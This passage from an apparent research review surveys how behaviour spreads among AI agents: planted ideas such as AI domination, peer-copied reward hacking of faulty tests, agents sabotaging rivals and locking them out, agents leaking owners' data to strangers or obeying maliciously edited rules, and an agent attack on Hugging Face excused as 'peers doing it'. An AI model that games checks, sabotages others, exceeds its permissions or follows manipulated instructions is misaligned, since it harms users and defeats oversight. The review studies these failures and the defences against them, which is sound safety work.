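Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that spread because agents that adopt them pass them on. They planted an idea in one of six agents that shared a coding project, then checked the other agents' notes for signs that they had adopted it. Harmless ideas, such as a passion for whale welfare, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

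When a harmful idea did spread, agents abandoned their assigned work and often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues that had not joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach only one colleague, and that colleague had to pass them on to the rest.

In a second set-up, agents met in pairs and forgot their conversations between meetings. If each meeting converts a new agent with probability *p*, the number of converted agents tends to grow when each one meets more than 1/*p* others. That is more than two others if *p* is 50%, and more than 100 if *p* is 1%. Some ideas survived ten such steps, but many became milder as agents restated them in their own words. Newer or more capable models were not always safer. When the planted instruction called for a specific action, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6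 refused and warned the next agent.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's own instructions made it almost immune to them. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop ideas that would overcome it, and in many cases the warned agent persuaded the other one to drop the idea. Agents with work to do also passed ideas on less often, mainly because the work distracted them. On a local copy of a social network for agents, no idea spread far through posts alone.

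Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson calls the risk easy to mitigate at present and adds that the results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread in real groups of agents.

### False reports

An agent can follow its norms and still do harm if it has the facts wrong. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested how well Claude models cope with a liar. In each episode, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts gave it overlapping reports, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find the liar by noticing whose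 reports contradicted the other scouts'.

Newer models were better at discounting the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. The test favoured the listeners, because three honest scouts outnumbered one liar and their reports overlapped. If an agent on the shared service reads a false notice about the request limit, it may have nothing to check the notice against.

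Greater suspicion has a drawback, which Anthropic measured in a test where groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, less often than if they had chosen at random.

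An agent that dismissed any report that contradicted the majority would be hard to fool in the first test but would fail the second. Distrust does not explain every low score in the second test, however, because agents sometimes keep a decisive fact to themselves or give it up too easily once the group seems to agree. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that a model can get better at judging whom to believe without simply becoming more suspicious.

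### Visible examples of rule-breaking

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that reward hacking spread much more strongly, even with no attacker or persuasive message. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six commercial models, fixing the designs and predictions in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, each defined as one session in which a model submitted work. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the faulty test and invited agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task honestly.

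When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions that said code passing the visible tests is accepted.

Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Teammates worked on the same problem, so some of this gap may come from problems that tempted all of them to cheat. In other experiments, Vaid avoided this difficulty by preparing the file and varying only its contents. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

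| Model | No cheat in the file | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

This is close to the test for sensitivity to convention described earlier, although here one example did most of the work.

Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but other agents could still see the rejected cheats in the file, and 34% of those agents cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. If sanctions work by informing observers, as appropriateness theory holds, a public rejection expresses disapproval but also shows observers how to cheat.

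Vaid offers two explanations, and both seem partly right. The label may act as permission, since the sentence about acceptance raised cheating even when agents had no example to copy. The file also supplies a working method, and a code snippet with no author or label raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

Agents may also have cheated to get the software to accept their work, which is the closest thing to a payoff in these experiments. But a note acknowledging that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in GPT-5.6 Terra, even though cheating still passed the test. These agents seem to have responded to what was legitimate as well as to what worked. The note had much less effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, where copying fell from 95% to 81%.

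The effect of seeing an accepted cheat could carry over to a new problem. When the new problem's file was empty, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was much smaller, at 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' latest code without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest.

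That gap may overstate the effect of having a cheating neighbour, because an agent that cheats early can convert its neighbours and so end up with cheating neighbours itself. Cheating also depended heavily on the task. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule.

Models differed just as sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But resistance does not seem to be a fixed trait of one company's models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that agents running on small open models could pass reward hacking on to agents running on stronger commercial models. According to Vaid, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study.

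Cheating has also spread when nobody planted the first example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. In all, 14% of the agents cheated, but a quarter audited, boycotted or complained.

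### When a teammate only talks about cheating

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found a much smaller effect. They formed 420 teams, each with three agents running on the same model and a scripted fourth member. The coding tasks again contained a faulty test, but each agent had a different task, so none could copy a teammate's code. The scripted member either announced that it had cheated and that everyone did so, announced that it had reported the problem honestly, or said nothing.

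Agents cheated in 62.9% of cases when the fourth member was silent and 66.2% when it admitted cheating. Models differed widely. Two Claude models never cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol always did, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating rate rose from 78.3% to 98.3%.

Timing explains part of this. In 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had already written the faulty test's answer into its code before the scripted agent sent its message, and it never read the message. Most DeepSeek agents had first tried an honest solution, so the message reached them while they were still deciding.

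Agents that cheated were also more likely to describe cheating as normal after hearing the admission (13.7%) than when the fourth member was silent (3.4%). One agent running on Kimi K3 wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", although it had heard from only one teammate. Anderson reports that an OpenAI agent gave a similar justification, "peers doing it", during an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Such remarks fit the idea that agents infer a norm from their peers, but a model's written reasoning does not always show why it acted.

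### Warnings and honest examples

Agents that follow the rule can influence the others too. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents copied a cheat that had no label. When an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, naming the rule and the faulty test, only 18 did. An endorsement from the cheater made no difference. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings.

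The warning worked much less well when the cheat was labelled "accepted". After reading it, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The warning's position also mattered. When an honest agent left a note in the shared file, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note. In the networks of 256 agents, warnings held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

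An honest example can reduce cheating even if it contains no warning. When Ozer and colleagues' scripted agent said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, cheating fell from 62.9% to 55.7% overall, and from 78.3% to 45.0% among DeepSeek agents. They suggest that the message showed agents that the honest option was acceptable on this team. The message did not help in a smaller set of teams that mixed models from different companies, where cheating was 65% with an honest teammate and 60% with a silent one.

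Many honest agents never warned their peers. The two Claude models told their users about the scripted agent's cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, while no other model did so in more than 20%. Yet only two Claude agents replied to the cheater in the chat. The instructions barred agents from discussing their tasks, so most of those who stayed silent were following the rules. A report may help the user correct the work later, but it cannot stop a teammate from copying the cheat in the meantime.

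Agents that knew a human auditor would read the chat were not clearly more likely to report the cheater. They did so in 31% of cases, compared with 29% for other agents. They posted about their own tasks twice as often as the other agents did, mostly to point out the faulty test. They may have treated the auditor as someone to report to.

### Minorities that never yield

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether some agents could overturn a convention by keeping to a rival one whatever the others did. Agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of two letters as a name. They gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see only its most recent meetings, usually the last five.

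The researchers started with a population in which everyone used the same letter, then introduced committed agents that always used the other one. The table shows how many it took to convert the population. The favoured letter is the one that populations of that model adopted more often when they started without a convention.

| Model | Population | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
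|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Leibo and colleagues cite a threshold of 25% for people, but the thresholds here varied much more than that single figure suggests, and often depended on the letter as well as the model. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one of the letters even when there were no committed agents.

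Before their first meeting, agents chose the two letters about equally often, so testing an agent on its own would not have revealed the preference. It appeared only after agents had met others, because they responded differently to equivalent histories depending on which letter was involved.

These models are now old, and all the agents in each population ran on the same model. The agents' only reason to prefer one letter was to match their partners, so the experiment concerns conventions rather than sacrifices for others.

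De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed the payoff as well. In each of their populations, which typically had 50 agents, every agent supported one of two opinions. At each step, one agent saw the opinions of all the others and stated its own. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed one equation:

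P(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))].

Here *m* runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to +1, when everyone holds the first. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures the model's own leaning. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1.

If β is greater than 1 and the leaning is weak enough, a population can get stuck on the opinion its members would otherwise reject. When β is 2, this can happen if *h* is between −0.27 and 0.27. The population can get stuck even when each agent has a clear preference. At either limit, an agent facing an evenly divided population would still choose its favoured opinion 74% of the time.

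The researchers added stubborn agents to populations of 50 running on Gemma 3 27B, then removed them. On a question about how to classify gender, 35 stubborn agents (41% of the enlarged population) reversed the majority, and it stayed reversed after they left. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the population returned to renewable energy even after exposure to 225 stubborn agents.

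No agent remembered earlier steps. The change lasted because each agent kept seeing a majority for the new opinion and joined it. Restarting the agents one at a time would not have reversed the change, since each would have seen the same majority.

### Agents that spread cooperation

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a committed minority of cooperators cannot get agents that choose by payoff to cooperate, but it might sway agents that respond to argument or example. *You Only Align Once*, which trained a persuasive defector, also trained persuasive cooperators, which it calls seed agents. In its game, two teams of five play ten rounds against each other. Before each round, the members of a team speak in turn and then vote on whether the team will cooperate. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The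 stakes are larger in some rounds.

Teams of unmodified Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one member with a seed agent raised this to 62.2%, and a team of five seed agents cooperated in 95.6%. Points go to the whole team, so the seed agent earns no more than its teammates, and they have no higher earner to copy.

Some of the increase came from the seed agent's own vote. When it could announce its vote but not argue for it, the team cooperated in 38% of rounds. A control agent trained on general reasoning problems raised cooperation to 41%. The seed agent's arguments therefore seem to account for about 24 of the 37 percentage points.

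Part of the effect remained after the researchers replaced the seed agents with unmodified ones. In teams that had contained one seed agent, cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3%, still far above the usual rate. The remaining agents could see the result of the previous round, so some may have continued a successful pattern without adopting the seed agent's reasons.

A seed agent's influence depended on how many others could hear it. In teams of ten, one seed agent raised cooperation from about 40% to nearly 100% in both scenarios tested. In teams of five, one seed agent had a large effect in one scenario and almost none in the other. Each result comes from only five runs, but the difference is plausible because a speaker in a larger team reaches more voters at once.

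Influence was much weaker when agents met only in pairs. In a simulation of 100 traders, cooperative seed agents usually completed trades with neutral agents. But trades between two neutral agents succeeded 38.2% of the time when seed agents made up half the population, compared with 34.8% without them. The difference was larger late in the simulation, at 55% with seed agents and 18% without. One persuasive agent may therefore influence a team meeting but have little effect on a large market.

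### What makes behaviour spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues found agents fairly easy to protect, while Vaid found that one accepted cheat could convert almost a whole team. In the first study, spreading a planted idea required agents to take on a new goal and recruit others, so agents with their own work often stopped pursuing it. In Vaid's study, the cheat helped agents finish work they already had, and they spread it by submitting their code. Having work to do can therefore protect an agent from a planted goal but make it more likely to adopt a cheat that helps with that work.

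The warnings also differed. The one in *Mind Viruses* was in the agent's own instructions and described the danger before the agent met anyone. Vaid's agents also had a rule against cheating from the start, but the label "accepted" gave them evidence that the rule no longer applied. Copying in GPT-4.1 fell only from 86% to 80% when a header stated that the shared file was for information only. A warning that also explained how an accepted submission could still break the rule might work better, but these experiments did not test one.

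Agents' existing preferences explain much of the remaining difference. De Marzo and colleagues' equation describes opinions and may not fit cheating, but it is a useful comparison. When a model has a strong leaning, its peers don't sway it in either direction, as with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Ozer and colleagues' teams. DeepSeek V4 Pro could move either way. Similarly, many models refuse an openly harmful idea but may treat a workaround for a broken test as ordinary practice.

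The equation also shows why a single test can mislead. Suppose two models, one with a β of 0.5 and the other with a β of 3, would each break a rule 7% of the time when their peers are evenly divided. If all their peers broke the rule, the first model would break it 17% of the time and the second 97% of the time. Distinguishing the two models therefore requires a test that varies what the peers do.

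Hu and colleagues found that reward hacking can cause a system to send more tasks to the agents that cheat, and that cheating solutions can survive when the system combines several candidate solutions into one answer. An agent that learned to cheat from a teammate may therefore receive more work because its scores are higher, which would give other agents more examples to copy.

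## Observations from live systems and realistic test environments

Most of the agents described so far chose from a short list of moves or worked on a task that researchers had built around one temptation. Agents in everyday use have email accounts, files and passwords, and strangers can ask them for almost anything. Evidence from such settings can show that a failure happens outside simplified games, but rarely how often, because nobody records all the occasions when nothing went wrong, and people mostly write about the incidents that surprised them. It also cannot show whether a type of agent is spreading unless someone tracks which agents users keep, copy and replace.

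Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *Agents of Chaos*. They did not try to estimate failure rates, and they argue that one counterexample is enough to prove a vulnerability, while proving robustness takes extensive evidence.

### Helpful agents and persistent strangers

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with six AI agents, often trying to make them misbehave. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account and a memory that lasted across conversations, and took part in group chats. The agents could also run commands on their own machines and edit their own instructions. The researchers let outsiders message the agents directly, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that connected the models to these tools. Some of the agents' failures may therefore reflect a careless set-up,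 though many real owners will probably be careless too.

The agents carried out most requests from strangers as long as nothing looked openly harmful. One sent a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another refused to give out its owner's Social Security number, but when the researcher asked for the whole email that contained the number, the agent sent it, including bank and medical details.

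Agents also went too far to please people who were not their owners. An agent called Ash promised to keep a researcher's secret. When the researcher pressed Ash to delete the email containing the secret, Ash disabled its owner's email program. The email stayed in the online mailbox, so the secret was no safer.

Ash later published a post that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy Ash offered. Ash first offered to remove the name, then deleted its notes on all the researchers, and finally agreed to leave the chat server. But it refused to show the researcher its whole memory file or to erase the file completely. When its owner told it it could stay, it immediately dropped its plan to leave.

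The complaint was fair, and a considerate agent should have responded to it. But Ash could not tell when it had done enough, which made it a little like the unconditional cooperators that let defectors spread. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training agents to be helpful and respond to distress made this kind of exploitation possible.

In another case, someone posed as Ash's owner. Ash caught the deception in a conversation where it was already suspicious, but in a new conversation, with no record of the earlier attempt, it deleted the files that held its memory and settings and accepted the impostor's changes to who controlled it. A resident that retaliates against a known defector has the same weakness if it forgets the defector between meetings.

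In the case most directly relevant to norm-following, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a constitution for the chat server, kept the ability to edit it, and later added harmful rules. Ash refused to act on these rules about half the time, but eventually complied in every case after the researcher reworded them. It removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. Without being asked, it also shared the constitution with another agent, which could have extended the researcher's control to that agent.

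An agent that only maximized its owner's gain would have had little reason to obey such a document. Ash treated it as a statement of how agents on that server should behave, and did not check who was changing it. Outsiders who can edit the rules an agent follows can use its willingness to follow rules to control it.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents tended to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". In terms of appropriateness theory, the agents often misjudged what kind of situation they were in and whom they were supposed to serve. Researchers exploited the agents here, but a hostile agent could send similar messages to thousands of resident agents with very little effort.

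### Refusals, warnings and false alarms

The same agents also refused several requests. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email, even after a researcher explained that it was a harmless exercise. The agent that had disclosed the bank details refused to alter them in the stored email. Another agent refused to broadcast a message meant to make other agents leak information and spread a false alarm. The agents seem to have been better at rejecting acts that are usually wrong than acts that were wrong because of who was asking. There are too few cases to tell whether one model was safer than the other.

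A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to each move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After reading Mira's summary of its recent work, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them to find out how their systems were organised. Mira agreed and said it would stop complying with such requests.

Here conversion worked in the residents' favour, and no researcher had prompted the warning. But Shapira and colleagues could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira might have complied again in a later conversation.

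Agents that readily pass on warnings can also spread false ones. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner invented an emergency and blamed it on a named person. Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts, and several participants soon wrote to ask what was going on.

Agents can also reach the right conclusion by an unreliable method. The agents Doug and Mira received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, and both correctly dismissed it as a trick. They checked by asking the owner's chat account, which was one of the accounts supposedly taken over, so the check would have reassured them just as much if the warning had been true. Each then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation.

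*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, describes similar trouble in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents built on different models work towards shared goals. Kozobarich calls the Village closer to a field site than a controlled experiment. At one point the agents built a computer game together, and each secretly rolled a virtual die every day. An agent that rolled a one became a saboteur and had to slip a reference to an egg into the game's code without the others noticing.

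One agent accidentally told the group that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent presented the log of the message, but others began to doubt the evidence, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. The group treated some innocent agents more harshly. DeepSeek mistook the untidy spacing in GPT-5's code for a hidden message about eggs, and the group voted GPT-5 out. It also voted out an agent that had suffered a technical failure, and did not reverse the decision after an administrator explained the failure.

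False accusations happen outside organised games too. Ash wrote about the deleted secret on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and another agent put Ash on its list of "arrests" for deleting a researcher's password without authorisation. In fact, the researcher had asked for the deletion, the password was fictional, and the email still existed. The listing seems to have had no practical effect on Ash. If services used such lists to decide which agents to admit, mistakes like this would shut out cooperative residents along with exploiters.

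### When agents have incompatible tasks

Agents can treat each other as invaders even when none of them is selfish or hijacked. Anthropic tested this in August 2026, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model were each assigned to rewrite one program in a different programming language. They worked on the same machine's software, so at most one could succeed, and at first none knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

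All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They then sabotaged each other's work, disabling accounts, shutting down rival programs and disguising malicious code as another agent's. An instruction to finish an ordinary task was enough to produce behaviour that other researchers had obtained by giving agents selfish personas.

The models differed greatly in how the conflict ended. Anthropic counted a truce when all three agents agreed on a resolution, which could just mean standing down. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. Newer models had also coped better with the lying scout. However, models in the Mythos class often locked the other agents out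 before making peace, so a high truce rate doesn't mean that they behaved well throughout.

A truce between agents may also fail to serve their users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned the task their users had set. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The contest ended the sabotage, but a user whose agent conceded might have preferred to be consulted.

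Each episode used three copies of one model, so the results do not show whether a group can resist invasion by a different model. A truce requires every agent's agreement. An Opus 4.6 agent might not agree to one with two Mythos 5 agents, and if they stood down while it continued, it would win. An experiment with mixed groups could show whether agents remain ready to make peace when grouped with one that is not.

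### Unequal agents in a real market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a less adversarial setting, in which agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, each given a $100 budget, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

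Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market for research. In two of the four markets, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants did not know which they had. In these mixed markets, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku.

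The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, users rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on average. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance.

Stronger agents therefore gained at the expense of weaker ones, but participants' impressions would have given them little reason to switch. In the copying simulations, users can compare what their agents earn. Where users get as little feedback as these participants did, a profitable type of agent might spread slowly or not at all. A business that tracked prices over thousands of deals would have less of this protection, because a difference of two or three dollars per item would be obvious.

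Some participants asked for a friendly negotiator, while others wanted one that bargained hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but the much higher prices they had asked for in their interviews explained almost all of the difference. After accounting for this, Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from aggressive instructions for buyers or sellers. In this market, users gained more from a better model than from more selfish instructions.

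With only 69 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The traders were also colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. Claude behaved very differently in Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive business simulation where Anderson reports that it lied to others and formed illegal cartels.

### Crawlers and crowded queues

Crawlers, the programs that collect training data for language models, are an example of failed restraint on the open internet. They are usually much simpler than language-model agents, but they pose the same problem as the assistants on the shared service.

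The stated policy of SourceHut, a code-hosting service, allowed crawlers that served search engines or archives and barred those that collected data for machine-learning models (DeVault, 2025). In June 2026, SourceHut reported that a network of crawlers collecting training data had got past its usual defences and made the service unstable (SourceHut, 2026). To keep the service running, SourceHut disabled many of its web pages, which also disrupted ordinary users.

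Smaller operators may stop running their own servers. *Thank you, AI* (2026) describes a developer's decision not to rebuild a personal code server after trouble with crawlers, and to rely on large hosting sites instead. Large sites can handle the load, but it can take a lot of computing. Ryabitsev (2026), in *Creepy crawlies*, reports that the servers for the Linux kernel's code keep 14 processor cores permanently busy producing pages for crawlers, which is more computing than all legitimate use of the site takes.

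These accounts don't establish that competition between AI companies causes the damage. A crawler that holds back may leave its owner with less data than rivals have, but Ryabitsev's account gives some reason to doubt that explanation. Anyone can download the complete history of the Linux code in one efficient operation. The crawlers instead request it page by page, from several billion possible addresses, many of which lead to duplicates. Their owners could use the efficient method without giving up any data. Some of the damage therefore looks more like a result of indifference to the burden on others than of competitive pressure.

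In an Anthropic experiment, language-model agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon overloaded it with automatic requests, sent up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

No selfish entrant had to invade this population, because all the agents responded to the shortage in the same way. Anthropic notes that copies of a model often make the same choice in the same situation. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new branch of their code the same name. A population like this can abandon restraint all at once, before any agent has time to copy another. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, though it expects the result to depend on the model and the agents' goals.

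### Agents that join in and agents that object

An agent can treat other agents' bad behaviour as a reason to continue its own. In 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a very hard cybersecurity test to work on independently. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them made contact with one another, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue, though it also considered the task impossible. Investigators found that none of the 1,200 had alerted OpenAI.

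Anderson cautions that agents probably found the group only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' conduct may have given them an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway, so the incident can't show how many agents the group converted.

Google DeepMind's mathematics agents had a more mixed response. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, 14 agents cheated by using the flaw in the grader, nine without much hesitation and five after holding back at first. Another 24 refused and took some action against the cheating, and the remaining 62 never noticed it.

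The five converts had an example to follow and an incentive to cheat. The instructions warned that the system would reject any fraudulent proof, but the agents could see such proofs passing the grader and entering the shared library, and one concluded that the warning was a bluff. A problem also closed as soon as someone submitted an accepted proof, so an agent could spend a long time on a genuine solution and lose the problem to a cheat that had taken a fraction of the effort. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, one agent's cheating did not prevent another from finishing honestly.

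The agents that objected to the cheating responded in several ways. One audited the library, told three colleagues privately that the proofs were worthless, and stopped work until someone restored order. Another confirmed that the flaw was real, declined to use it and posted a public warning. Others asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed repairs to the grader.

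None of this stopped the cheating. Before it began, the agents had honestly solved 37 of the 71 problems in just under an hour. The cheaters got through the other 34 in about half that time, even though 24 agents objected and only 14 cheated. Most of the honest agents still didn't know about the cheating when no problems were left. Refusing to take part did not slow the cheaters either, because it left them more of the remaining problems.

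The agents' complaints identified the flaw and suggested fixes, and the researchers read them after the run. The Next Web reports that the channels that spread the exploit also allowed agents to discover it and warn each other, so cutting off communication would have prevented the discovery and warnings too. The behaviour appeared again in independent runs, so it was probably not a one-off. However, at least one objector guessed that the problems were a test of its alignment, and agents might object less often if they did not suspect a test.

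During the run, the objectors sent complaints to a channel they believed was a direct line to the organisers, but nobody was monitoring it. They also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it.

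## Tests of reputation, punishment, exclusion and contracts as protection

Researchers have tested several mechanisms that would give agents the powers the objectors in Google DeepMind's run lacked. Most of the tests measure only whether a mechanism gets similar agents to cooperate, which is easier than protecting them from an agent built to exploit them.

### Punishment

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied a game in which agents can cheat and others can give up points to punish them. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapts the game for language models. An agent gains about 30 points by cheating on a test. Any other agent can then give up 20 points to take 90 from the cheat. Cheating therefore raises an agent's expected score only if it is punished less than a third of the time.

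When punishment deters cheats, every honest agent benefits, but only the punisher loses the 20 points. An agent that leaves punishment to others therefore earns more than one that does its share. If users copied high earners, punishers would become rarer and cheats could return.

Axelrod's solution was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. With the same penalties, an agent that ignores a cheat avoids losing 20 points but may lose 90, so it should punish if the chance of a penalty for staying silent is above 22%. Punishing silent agents also uses up points, so agents could fail to do that too. But where almost everyone punishes, there are few cheats and few silent agents, so maintaining the norm takes few points.

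Punishment can enforce bad rules as well as good ones. Anagnou and Salge cite Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 result that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group. If agents reliably lose 90 points for breaking a rule, they do better to obey it whenever they would lose fewer points by obeying, whether the rule tells them to share food or to hand money to a bully. Which rules a group enforces depends largely on historical accident. Punishment can therefore protect a population of cheats from honest entrants as well as a cooperative population from selfish ones.

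Horiguchi and colleagues ran ten games in which groups of seven agents, running on GPT-4, a model that is now very old, were all prompted to be bold and vengeful. In two games almost everyone cheated, and agents punished those who tried to punish cheating, on the grounds that enforcement disrupted order. In two others, a cheat retaliated against an honest agent for punishing another cheat. The researchers call this a kind of metanorm, but it penalised enforcement, which is the opposite of what Axelrod's did.

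In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote a short personality for each agent, and the personalities of high scorers passed to the next generation. Over 40 generations, two of five populations quickly eliminated cheats, while another cheated heavily. None of these experiments introduced an outsider, so they show which norms can form but not how well those norms resist an entrant.

Agents can also punish too much. Vallinder and Hughes added costly punishment to their donor game, and Anagnou and Salge report that the Claude agents used it sparingly and did somewhat better. The Gemini agents punished so often that they lost resources.

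### Choosing whether to live with sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent chose to join a group with sanctions or one without, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's fund. The fund grew by 60% and its members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to punish another member by taking three tokens from them, or to reward another member with one.

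If all seven join the group with sanctions and six contribute everything, the seventh gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. The other six can cancel this gain by spending one token each on punishment, which takes 18 tokens from the free-rider. If only five of them do so, the free-rider loses 15 tokens and still has a small net gain.

The table compares four of the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier study.

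| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% by the final rounds | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |
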